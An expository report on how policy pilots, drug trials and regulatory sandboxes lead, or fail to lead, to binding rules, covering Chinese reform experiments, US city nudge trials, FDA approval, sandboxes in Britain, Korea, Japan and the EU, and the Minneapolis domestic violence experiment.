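This might do little harm if Beijing allowed for it. Wang and Yang tested whether it did, using changes in county land revenue unrelated to the policy on trial. Counties earn money by selling land for development, and in some years they earn much more because of interest rates and local terrain. If a test county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Central officials seem to have credited the policy with some of the county's good luck.

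Once a policy spread beyond the test sites, its estimated effect on local growth was 74% smaller. That number is rough because growth is a crude measure of what many of these policies were meant to achieve, but a smaller effect after expansion is consistent with all the study's other findings.

One long experiment shows the value of going slowly. From the early 2000s the government gave more than 1,100 counties greater control over their budgets. The counties chosen in the first two years were much richer than the rest, and richer counties grew faster under the policy, so a decision after two years would have been based mostly on counties that benefited. Later rounds added poorer counties, which did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the policy would have had no net effect nationally, because gains in some counties would have offset losses in others. The experiment ended in 2015 and the policy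 never went national.

### Letters and emails in American cities

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, ran with 30 American cities between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested nudges, which are small changes in wording or presentation that leave rules and prices the same. In one, a city sent a simpler letter to some people with unpaid traffic fines and the usual letter to the rest, then compared how many paid within three months. A city has much less to lose from adopting a new letter than a ministry does from a tax reform.

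Most obstacles to adoption were absent from the start. The changes were cheap, city lawyers had approved them, and the staff who would have to adopt them had helped design them. From March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used the new version since its trial. They got answers for all 73 trials, and in 20 cases (27%) the department had used it.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive effect that could have been due to chance, and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit. Cities adopted nudges with larger effects somewhat more often, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

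Adoption depended on whether the city already sent the letter or email. Cities adopted the tested version in 67% of trials that altered an existing one (14 of 21), but in only 12% of trials that created a new one (6 of 52). The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and nudge specialists, to predict the results. On average, they expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

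The researchers blame organisational inertia, the tendency of an organisation to keep doing what its routines already provide for. A city that posts a tax reminder every year has staff, a budget and a date for it, so changing the wording takes little effort. A reminder invented for a trial has none of these, so it stops unless somebody sets them up. Whenever a city did not adopt a new letter, it sent nothing at all after the trial.

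Money doesn't explain the gap, which was just as large for emails as for paper. Differences between cities don't explain it either, since it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. But they could not randomly assign trials to new or existing letters, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

Evidence seemed to affect adoption where a routine already existed. In 21 trials of existing letters, cities adopted 90% of the versions with a significant benefit and 45% of the others, though these percentages rest on only a handful of cases. When asked what would help them adopt a successful nudge, city officials rated having senior decision-makers make it a priority as most useful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least useful.

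### Comparing the three

The three rates can't be ranked, because the researchers counted different things.

| | Innovation Center | China | American cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption means | CMS expands the model after the actuary certifies it | A central document applies the policy nationwide | The city uses the tested version again, even once |
| Approval before the test | CMS, the health department and the White House budget office | A central ministry | City lawyers and communications staff |
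| Adoption rate | 6% | 54% | 27% |
| Time | Median of 6 years, successes only | Mean of 2.25 years, failures included | Not measured; follow-up after 2 to 6 years |

The Innovation Center's rate would be much higher if it counted every model that had some lasting effect on Medicare, and a Chinese ministry's would be lower if an actuary had to be 90% sure that a pilot would save money. The city figure would fall to about 20% if it included the 27 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team began and abandoned. A city can also adopt a new letter without making a binding rule.

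Still, some causes appear in more than one group. Inertia is probably part of why the diabetes programme took as long as it did. CMS took three years to write the Pioneer model into an existing programme, but for diabetes it first had to create a new kind of supplier. The ambulance rule is a counterexample, because it also went into existing programmes but took six years.

Whether a policy is adopted also depends on whether the people who started it stay. In the American cities, the new version survived in 33% of trials where someone from the original team still worked in the department, and in 19% of those where the whole team had left. That gap could be chance, but Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in China, where the rate at which other places took up a policy fell by about 40% as soon as the local leader who had created it moved on. The longer a pilot and the decision after it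 take, the more likely its champions are to have left before anyone can adopt it.

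## Why do drug trials lead to binding decisions?

Drug trials lead to binding decisions because the company that owns the drug will press for a decision and the law obliges a regulator to make one, even if nobody in government champions the drug. In the United States, since 1962, no company has been allowed to sell a new drug until trials have shown that it works. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the results and approves or refuses the drug. Congress therefore decided what could follow from a good result long before anyone ran the trial.

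### A law that was there first

Before 1962 a company only had to show that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling unless the FDA objected within a set time. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. They also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug does what its maker claims, and they barred sales until the FDA had approved the drug.

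An approval is a binding rule about one product. The FDA issues it under delegated authority, so it needs no new statute. Medicare's Innovation Center has similar authority, but nobody outside the government can apply to have a Medicare model expanded and demand an answer, as a drug company can for its product. A new drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and its owner loses money every month. By contrast, when American cities did nothing after a trial of a new letter, the letter lapsed and no one in particular was worse off.

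This is still looser than a trigger rule, which would set the decision for each result in advance. FDA officials weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, and they can refuse it or ask for another trial.

A Hewlett Foundation essay describes an opposite case, American food aid. Analysts had documented how the system wasted money and distorted local markets, and had costed several alternatives. Congress had debated reform for at least ten years without making the main changes. The evidence was good enough, but no official had to rule on it by a set date.

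### From the first patient to approval

Companies test a drug in people in three phases. In phase I, a few dozen people take it, mainly so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase II, a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase III is usually a larger randomised trial that compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment, and it normally supplies the main evidence for the FDA.

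Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the size and length of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. The table compares their success rates with newer ones from Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Length in months | Success rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success rate, Citeline |
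|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 51 | 27.8 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34.0 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38.0 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | | 16.2 | 88% | 92% |
| All four | | 116.0 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The lengths of the stages add up to 9.7 years, but companies often start one stage before the previous one has finished. With these overlaps, the average drug takes 7.2 years from the first patient to approval.

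Recent programmes look slower, although the figures come from different data. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median total time for clinical development at 10 years in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports a median of 8.9 years in 2024. Between the two years, the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, and the gaps between successive trials grew by three months.

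Artificial intelligence has so far done more to raise the success rate in phase I trials than to save time. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, puts the phase I success rate of small companies' AI-enabled drugs at 75%, well above that of comparable companies. Their phase II success rate was about the same as everyone else's, and too few had reached the end of phase III to judge.

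Drug trials don't lead to adoption more often than other pilots. Citeline's 6.7% success rate is close to the 6% of Medicare models that CMS had expanded by 2025. Only about 7 in 100 drug programmes reach the FDA, which then approves more than nine in ten. Companies abandon the rest, and they have been doing so earlier. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for signs of benefit from the start. These rates count a drug separately for each disease, so the share of drugs that reach the market for at least one use is higher. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises multiplying the phases' success rates together as biased, and instead compares the number of drugs that enter phase I with the number that win a first approval.

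### The review clock

The law gives the FDA 180 days to act on an application, but in practice the agency works to targets it has negotiated with the industry since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The target is ten months for most new drugs, or six if the drug would be a major advance, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA aims to meet the target in 90% of cases, and a drug whose review runs late stays off the market until it is approved.

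The average of 16.2 months is longer than either target, probably because some companies have to do more work and apply again. Cancer drugs took 9.6 months on average, and drugs for pain and anaesthesia took 31.7. Even the slowest group's average was less than half of the 5.6 years between the Individual Budgets result and the Care Act. A company can start selling on the day of approval, so there is almost no commencement lag.

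### Approval, routine use and new law

Approval makes a drug available, but doctors may take years to prescribe it routinely, and approval does not change drug law. People often treat these delays as one, "the time from research to practice".

Morris and colleagues give two examples from the treatment of heart attacks. Experts took six years to turn the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs into a standard recommendation. Doctors gave patients lidocaine to prevent abnormal heart rhythms for 25 years without any evidence that it worked. Both treatments were available, and practice was slow to respond to either strong evidence or a lack of evidence.

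The seven British case studies by Hanney and colleagues cover a longer period, from when someone first defined a treatment or policy and chose it for testing to when the government began a national roll-out. The table shows five of the studies.

| Case | Total years | From first research review to first policy statement | From policy statement to roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | 23 | 7 | 0 |
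| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Screening for swollen arteries | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| Talking therapy for depression | 49 | 12 | 10 |
| Bans on smoking around others | 39 | 19 | 1 |

The two drugs reached patients as soon as there was a policy, because their makers were ready to supply them. Therapy for depression took ten years to reach patients after its policy, largely because the health service had too few trained therapists. The smoking bans needed new law, and almost half of their 39 years passed between the first review of the research and the first policy statement. For the widespread ban on tobacco advertising, that stage took 30 years.

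Seven cases are too few to show what is typical, and all seven succeeded. Some of the dates are estimates. The drugs' delays may also be longer than they would be today, because NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, started work in 1999. When a large trial of amlodipine stopped early because more patients were dying on the older treatment, NICE brought forward the revision of its guideline.

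### Why the answer keeps coming out as 17 years

None of the three studies behind the 17-year figure measured how long research took to change the law, and only Balas and Boren's followed research through to its use in practice. Morris and colleagues suspect that the three arrived at similar figures partly because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture longer delays.

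The starting point can change the answer more than tenfold. Except for the first line, which comes from Sertkaya and colleagues, these figures are from the studies that Morris and colleagues collected:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Application to the FDA | Approval | 1.4 |
| First tests in people | Approval | 7.5 |
| Synthesis of the chemical | Approval | 11.5 |
| First published description of the treatment | Highly cited study of it | 24 |

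The last figure covers only ideas that succeeded. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that a quarter of highly cited basic discoveries with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after 20 years.

Governments use estimates of the lag to judge whether medical research is worth the money. One British estimate put the health return on heart research at 9% a year assuming a 17-year lag, 13% assuming 10 years, and 6% assuming 25 years. Some of that time is useful, because trials have to last long enough to show whether a treatment is safe and works. Hanney and colleagues therefore recommend using the word "lag" only for delays that serve no purpose.

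In 2020 *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took less than eight months from the first volunteer's dose on 23 April 2020 to authorisation in Britain on 2 December. The companies announced the final trial result on 18 November, and the British regulator authorised the vaccine two weeks later under an existing emergency power. But researchers had worked on coronaviruses and the vaccine's messenger RNA technology for many years before the trial, so the process took well over a decade if counted from the start of that work.

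### RECOVERY

The fastest case in the pandemic involved an old drug. RECOVERY was a British platform trial, meaning that it tested several treatments at once under one set of rules and in one network of hospitals. Researchers could add or drop a treatment without starting a new trial. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the drugs being tested. Because one usual-care group could serve as the comparison for every drug, the trial needed far fewer patients than separate trials of each drug would have.

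The RECOVERY trial began recruiting on 19 March 2020, and 132 hospitals had joined by 3 April. By 8 June the researchers had randomised 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. Of these, 2,104 received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, and 4,321 were in its comparison group. On 5 June the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine, which many hospitals were using, did not help. They announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began.

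Dexamethasone cut deaths within 28 days by 2.8 percentage points, preventing about one death for every 36 patients treated. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* notes that the risk of death fell by 36% for patients on ventilators and by 18% for those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. Patients who needed neither did no better and may have done worse. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which can bias a trial when the outcome is a matter of judgment but matters much less when the outcome is death.

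The government changed its clinical guidance the same day. In *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022) tracked steroid use in 237 hospitals. They estimate that the share of Covid patients on oxygen who received a steroid jumped from 29% to 49% immediately after the announcement. It reached 75% to 80% by January 2021. Patients over 80 were much less likely to get the drug than younger patients who were just as ill.

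American hospitals moved quickly too. At the University of Pennsylvania, a committee that had advised against routine steroids reversed its advice in July. In a group of 22 other hospitals, steroid use rose as soon as the researchers posted a draft, and *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* found no further rise when a journal published the researchers' paper.

| Test | First participant | Main result | Decision | In use |
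|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY, dexamethasone | 19 March 2020 | 16 June 2020 | 16 June 2020 (guidance) | 16 June 2020 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 23 April 2020 | 18 November 2020 | 2 December 2020 (UK authorisation) | 8 December 2020 |

No binding rule changed after RECOVERY. Regulators had approved dexamethasone for other illnesses long before, and doctors were free to prescribe it for Covid. Conditions were also unusually good for a quick answer, with thousands of new patients every week and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure. The trial could have been even faster. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* calculates that it enrolled 15% of Covid patients in British hospitals, with recruitment rates ranging from 3% to 80%.

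### Approving drugs on a substitute measure

For most diseases, a trial takes longer than 28 days to show whether a drug works. Finding out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer can take many years, so researchers often use a substitute outcome measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks on a scan. During the HIV/AIDS crisis, patients pressed the FDA to accept this kind of evidence, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company win approval for a drug for a serious condition based on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit is real. Until it does, the drug's label must state that the benefit is not yet established, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

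*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, counting each use of a cancer drug separately. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 had been withdrawn and 23 were still awaiting a decision. For 27 of the 90, trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer. Only 25 of the 51 converted approvals had that evidence, because the FDA often accepted a substitute measure instead of survival at conversion, as it had at the first approval.

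Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare about 76,000 extra years of life in total, but three approvals accounted for 68% of those years. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. About 30,000 patients received drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Quality of life matters too, but the evidence on it is also thin. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs, of which 35 reported on quality of life and 14 found an improvement.

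Many confirmatory trials were late. For 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017, the FDA allowed a median of 49 months to finish the trials, according to *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*. By the end of 2020, 16 of the drugs had not been converted to regular approval, and nine of those had no completed confirmatory trial. The median for finished trials was 16 months, but that figure leaves out the unfinished ones.

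Companies have less incentive to finish a trial once the drug is on sale. Before approval, a company loses money by delaying a trial, but afterwards it is already earning from the drug, and the trial may lead to the drug's withdrawal. Approval times fit this explanation. Drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, against 3.7 years for the others, though that could also be because weaker drugs need longer trials to show any effect. In December 2022, 30 years after accelerated approval began, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants one.

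### What other policies can borrow

A legislature can copy some features of drug trials for any policy. Before the test begins, it can give an agency the power to act on the results, write down the question the test must answer, and set a date by which an official must decide. Medicare's Innovation Center already has the first two, but no deadline.

The burden of proof is harder to copy. A drug company pays for its trials and can't sell the drug if they fail, and the regulator that judges them has no stake in the sales. A government usually proposes, pays for and judges its own pilot, as with Individual Budgets, and a legislature can pass a law that hasn't been tested. The drug model fits better where a company wants permission to sell something, which is why some people propose requiring approval before AI models are released.

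Binding decisions also rely on the product staying the same. A tablet in a pharmacy contains the same chemical as the one in the trial, so the trial result should apply to it if the patients are similar. By contrast, Medicare's diabetes programme lost its lifetime benefit between certification and launch, and Chinese reforms had much weaker effects on growth once they spread beyond the test sites. Some medical products do change, and the FDA now lets makers of some medical software agree future changes in advance.

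Drug regulators can also usually say beforehand what counts as success. The income experiments measured work, but the debate then moved to divorce. Unlike drugs, some rules can't be tested on individuals. A smoking ban changes the air for everybody in a bar, so a trial would have to compare whole towns, and those towns would probably need their own law before it could start.

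## Do regulatory sandboxes change the rules they suspend?

Sometimes they do, but governments often renew the exception and leave the rule as it was. A firm usually enters a sandbox because an existing rule forbids or may forbid its product, and the test may suggest that the rule should change for everyone. But the government usually has no duty to decide anything when the test ends, whereas the FDA must decide on a drug application.

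### How a sandbox works

In South Korea, for example, developers of delivery robots use video of streets to improve the robots' driving. Footage is more useful to them when faces aren't blurred, but privacy law restricts the use of unblurred footage because passersby never agreed to it.

A developer that wants an exception applies with a test plan. In Japan, a firm sends its plan to the ministers responsible for the industry and for the rule, and an expert committee considers it, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *規制のサンドボックス制度（新技術等実証制度）について* (2025).

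A regulator that accepts a firm into its sandbox can offer guidance, a waiver or both. Guidance explains how existing law applies to the product, and officials sometimes conclude that nothing forbids it. A waiver sets aside a particular rule for that firm. Regulators can waive only the rules they have power over, so Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can relax its own rules but not an act of Parliament. Korea and Japan passed laws that let ministers suspend other rules for a test.

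The waiver comes with safeguards. Kwon (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, a patent attorney's guide to the Korean scheme, compares the permit to a conditional licence to experiment. The permit covers only the rules it names, and the firm must tell users about it and when it expires. The firm stays liable for any damage, and officials can stop the test if the firm breaks a condition or anyone's health or safety suffers. The people at risk may not have chosen to take part. In May 2026, for example, the science ministry let a trauma care system record unconscious patients without prior consent, provided the hospital sought consent afterwards and removed identifying details.

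Each test has a time limit, which in Korea is two years with a possible extension of two more. At the end, a firm whose product complies with the ordinary rules can sell it. If a rule still forbids the product, the firm has to stop unless the government changes the rule or extends the exception, which is nearly always easier.

### The British scheme and its imitators

The FCA announced its sandbox in 2015 and opened it to applicants in May 2016. Firms have used it to test new ways of lending, investing and making payments. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, law professor Allen's review of the first ten years, describes how fast the idea spread. More than 50 countries set up their own version, and by 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted about 100 sandboxes in fields as different as self-driving cars and legal services.

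A joint sandbox run across several countries by an international network of financial regulators did much worse. The network invited applications in October 2020 and required firms to qualify separately in each country where they wanted to operate. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

Most research on sandboxes concerns money. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements studied the British scheme in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare a firm's fundraising before and after it entered with that of similar firms that had not entered by then. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain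 patents.

The FCA picked the firms, and it may have picked ones that investors would have backed anyway. Comparing each firm with its own past removes part of that problem. Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox reduced uncertainty about the rules and gave investors better information, but they accept that investors may also have treated admission as the FCA's endorsement. If so, some of the gain may have come at the expense of firms the FCA turned away.

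### What regulators learn

Allen's main complaint is that these studies measure funding, survival and patents, not whether sandboxes have improved regulation. The FCA showed the same bias in its own 2017 report. It praised the sandbox for getting products to market sooner, helping firms raise finance and allowing more products to be tested. The report's only finding about the public was that officials had worked with firms on safeguards.

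Allen also doubts that regulators can learn much from the firms in a sandbox. Firms that already comply with the law don't need one, and firms that think the law doesn't apply to them won't ask for one. Officials who have chosen a firm have a stake in its success, so they may tell other regulators less about what goes wrong.

Canada is a worrying example. Douglas Sarro, a law professor whose work Allen cites, found that provincial regulators went on using sandbox arrangements to supervise crypto trading platforms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. Regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or once it had done enough harm to attract public attention. The sandbox arrangements had become the regular regime, and regulators had not made the deliberate choice of a new rule that the test was supposed to inform.

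Live testing may also be an inefficient way to learn. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on financial inclusion found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandboxes without live testing. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs.

Japanese figures support the same conclusion. Japan's economy ministry (METI) had approved 21 sandbox plans by March 2026, according to its *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果（令和8年1月～3月）* (2026). It had also given 302 answers under a simpler scheme, in which a firm describes a planned business and asks whether a rule applies to it. In the 12 months to March 2026, the ministry approved no sandbox plans and gave 15 answers. Most firms seem to want to know whether a rule applies to them more than they want an exemption from it, though some may avoid the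 sandbox because applying is a burden.

Defenders of sandboxes put more weight on speed. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argued in 2023 that the EU's AI Act was already partly out of date while legislators were still debating it, and that a sandbox can adjust much faster. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* makes the related argument that regulators who watch a product in use can see where the risks arise and fit the requirements to them. A test may show that the existing rule was right, or it may lead officials to change their guidance, which takes far less time than amending a law and would not appear in a count of amended laws.

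These are fair points, and Allen has no evidence that regulators learn nothing. But regulators could easily answer the question by publishing, after each test, which rule was in the way and what they decided to do about it. Nine years after the FCA's sandbox opened, the data policy think tank CIPL (2025) was still recommending that regulators publish exit reports and use the findings to shape policy.

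### South Korea's permits

South Korea has gone further than most countries in connecting its sandbox to legislation. The scheme began in January 2019. By January 2022 officials had approved 632 cases, including mobile driving licences, delivery robots and a loan comparison service, according to smartcity.go.kr's *3 years of regulatory sandbox implementation, publication of regulatory sandbox white paper*. By then, firms also had a way to request a change in the law that blocked them.

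An official count of the rules themselves appears in Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*. It covers the 227 cases approved by April 2020:

| State of the rule, April 2020 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Change completed | 9 | 4% |
| Change partly completed | 18 | 8% |
| Change in preparation | 64 | 28% |
| No change reported | 136 | 60% |

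The 4% is an early figure, from when the scheme was only 15 months old. The government normally expected to revise a rule after the permit had expired, which could take four years, so the final share was almost certainly higher. But a change "in preparation" may never happen. The count also covers permits rather than laws, so a single amendment could settle several cases.

Complaints about slow amendment have continued. Yun (2026) reports in *Care Robots* that officials took four months just to decide whether care robots were medical or welfare devices. The law gives them 30 days to process an application, but disagreements between agencies have held some up for more than a year. Six ministries run sandboxes in eight sectors, and applications to the one for information technology fell from 110 to 67 in two years.

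Yun also reports that officials have repeatedly approved similar or identical projects while giving less priority to easing the rules. This complaint is the most telling because a regulator learns much less from the tenth test of an idea than from the first, and by then each new firm is applying for permission to do something that an amendment could have allowed everyone to do.

The government has responded several times. In November 2024 it expanded what Asia Economy's *Government Officially Launches 'Planning-Type Regulatory Sandbox' for Task Discovery* calls a planned sandbox, in which officials choose the problem and recruit firms to test solutions. Officials hoped this would lead to broader changes than waiting for firms to apply. According to Kwon, the government issued standard guidelines for all ministries in 2025 because tests kept running into excessive conditions, unclear measures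 of success and delays in revising the law. Reviews were due to become shorter and permits longer from 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased... Lower Barriers for Business Activities* (2025). Longer permits let a firm keep operating while it waits for an amendment, but they also give ministries less reason to hurry.

The scheme's clearest success is an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act, which the National Assembly passed on 20 August 2026. Developers of some services that needed original voice recordings or video, such as tools that detect phone scams, had been able to test them only inside the sandbox. The amendment will let any developer use lawfully collected personal data to build AI if anonymised or pseudonymised data is not sufficient and the project serves a recognised public interest. It takes effect in 2027,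 six months after its formal publication.

Developers still need stronger safeguards and approval for each use from the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. In practice, the new rule looks much like a permanent sandbox open to everyone. That may be the right approach when risk varies so much between projects.

How much the tests contributed is harder to say. Kwon presents the amendment as an experiment turning into a general rule. But Kwon describes three permits, and officials granted two of them in May 2026 and the third, for a scam detector, on 30 July, three weeks before the vote. Those tests can't have produced much evidence by then. Earlier tests may have, or legislators may simply have seen that officials kept granting the same exception.

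### E-scooters in Japan and England

Japan and England both ran limited trials of electric scooters, which fitted badly into traffic laws written for cars and motorcycles. Japan created its regulatory sandbox in June 2018. Rental firms first let people ride without a licence on university campuses, where the traffic rules for public roads did not apply. They then moved to public roads under a separate exemption scheme. Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and the new rules took effect in July 2023. The total lag was 5.1 years, even counted from the creation of the sandbox.

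In England, riding a private e-scooter on a public road is illegal. In July 2020 the government allowed rental scooters in selected areas, in trials it expected to last a year. In May 2022 it promised a transport bill that would create a legal category for such vehicles, but by the end of the year it had dropped the bill from its programme. It published the national evaluation of the trials in December 2022. Parliament has still not passed a law, and ministers have repeatedly extended the trials. A 2025 extension runs to May 2028, nearly eight years after the trials began.

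A lack of evidence doesn't seem to have held England back, since ministers had promised the bill before the evaluation came out. They could extend the trials under powers they already had, whereas a bill needed time in Parliament. The extensions probably also reduced the pressure to legislate, because they let rental firms stay in business and cities keep the scooters. Two countries are too few to establish any of this, and Japan's sandbox does not always work so well. The government had approved 32 plans by February 2025, but the Cabinet Secretariat's summary picks out only two examples that led to new rules or new business. One is the scooters, and the other is the use of blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to give notice when someone transfers a debt.

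### The FDA's software pilot

The FDA reviews medical devices one product at a time, which suits a pacemaker better than an app that its maker updates every few weeks. In 2017 the agency chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The pilot was meant to assess the company as well as the product, so that a company that proved good at developing and monitoring software could release lower-risk products with a shorter review or none.

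But Congress had not changed the law, so the FDA couldn't let anyone skip the ordinary review. It could only test the new assessment alongside the old one, on a small number of products. In 2018, three senators asked whether the agency had the legal authority for the scheme. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the new approach would need legislation.

The FDA learned something from the pilot about how to judge a software company, but it took five years to reach a conclusion about its own powers that it could largely have reached at the start. Congress did not adopt precertification. In December 2022 it gave the agency a narrower power, to approve a maker's planned changes to a device in advance.

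| Test | Start | Main result | Rule adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, e-scooters | After June 2018 | Several tests, no single date | April 2022 | July 2023 |
| England, e-scooters | July 2020 | December 2022 | None | |
| FDA, Pre-Cert | 2017 | September 2022 | None | |
| Korea, personal data for AI | After January 2019 | Several tests, no single date | August 2026 | Due in 2027 |

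### The European Commission's proposal

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for national sandboxes. The definition in its *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* requires that the experiment "results in evidence-based regulatory learning", so a scheme that only helped firms raise money would not count. The Commission denies that sandboxes are a way to deregulate, and expects safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights to stay in place during a test.

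The Commission's proposed common principles for regulatory sandboxes are meant for fields that EU law does not yet cover, according to its press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). The AI Act already requires every member state to set up or join an AI sandbox. The Commission chose a non-binding recommendation so that all member states would take part and could adapt it to their own systems. It did not prepare an impact assessment, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government briefing for parliament.

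In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if national tests kept exposing the same unnecessary rule and somebody collected the results. But the EU has encouraged sandboxes for some time without requiring anyone to act on them. Its member states had already adopted a common definition of sandboxes in November 2020 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses as tools for better regulation*, 2020).

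The member states agreed the new recommendation in less than three months. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported the agreement on 4 December. Under the recommendation, countries should set clear conditions for entry, have procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm, follow guidance on collecting and analysing the results, and plan an exit strategy, meaning a route to market for the product. Governments remain free to leave the rule that stood in the product's way unchanged.

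## What has it cost when law moved ahead of the evidence?

The cost was clearest in California, where the state spent at least $1 billion a year from 1996 on smaller school classes, and schools staffed many of them with teachers who lacked full credentials. Elsewhere the cost is harder to measure, partly because researchers have no comparison group when a law covers everyone. All four cases here began with a serious test, but officials or legislators acted before anyone had tested something that turned out to matter.

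### Arrests in Minneapolis

In the early 1980s American police rarely arrested anyone for a minor assault at home. They usually calmed the couple down or told one of them to leave. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) used a lottery to decide whether officers in each case should arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours or give advice. The experiment ran from 17 March 1981 to 1 August 1982 and produced 314 cases, none involving severe injury. Researchers then tracked repeat violence for six months.

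| Police action | Repeat violence in police records | Repeat violence reported by victims |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 19% | 37% |
| Sending the suspect away | 24% | 33% |

Arrest had the lowest rate on both measures, but the evidence was weaker than the table makes it look. On each measure, only one alternative was clearly worse than arrest, and it was a different one each time. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases, and only about half of the victims completed all the interviews.

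Sherman and Berk recommended arrest in most such cases, but they thought it premature for states to pass laws requiring it. Minneapolis kept most arrested suspects in jail overnight, while other cities might release them within an hour. The researchers' regular calls to victims may also have deterred some suspects. And with so few cases, the researchers could have missed groups for whom arrest made matters worse.

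Minneapolis changed its policy in early March 1984, a month before the report came out, to require officers who chose not to make an arrest to explain why in writing. According to Sherman and Harris (2015), more than half of state legislatures went further and made arrest mandatory for minor domestic assaults during the 1980s, partly because of the experiment. Feminist groups had been pressing for arrests since the 1970s, so some of these laws would probably have passed anyway. For *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, Sherman and Cohn surveyed police departments in 117 cities. More than a third of the respondents said that the experiment had influenced their policy, but some departments with an arrest policy did not recognise the experiment.

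Researchers tried to repeat the experiment in six cities between 1985 and 1990. In Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee, arrest worked no better than the other responses, according to a summary by NRCDV, a resource centre on domestic violence. Some of the studies found an early benefit that often faded within a year. Sherman and Harris write that, across five replications, arrest consistently reduced repeat offending by suspects with jobs but doubled it among unemployed suspects.

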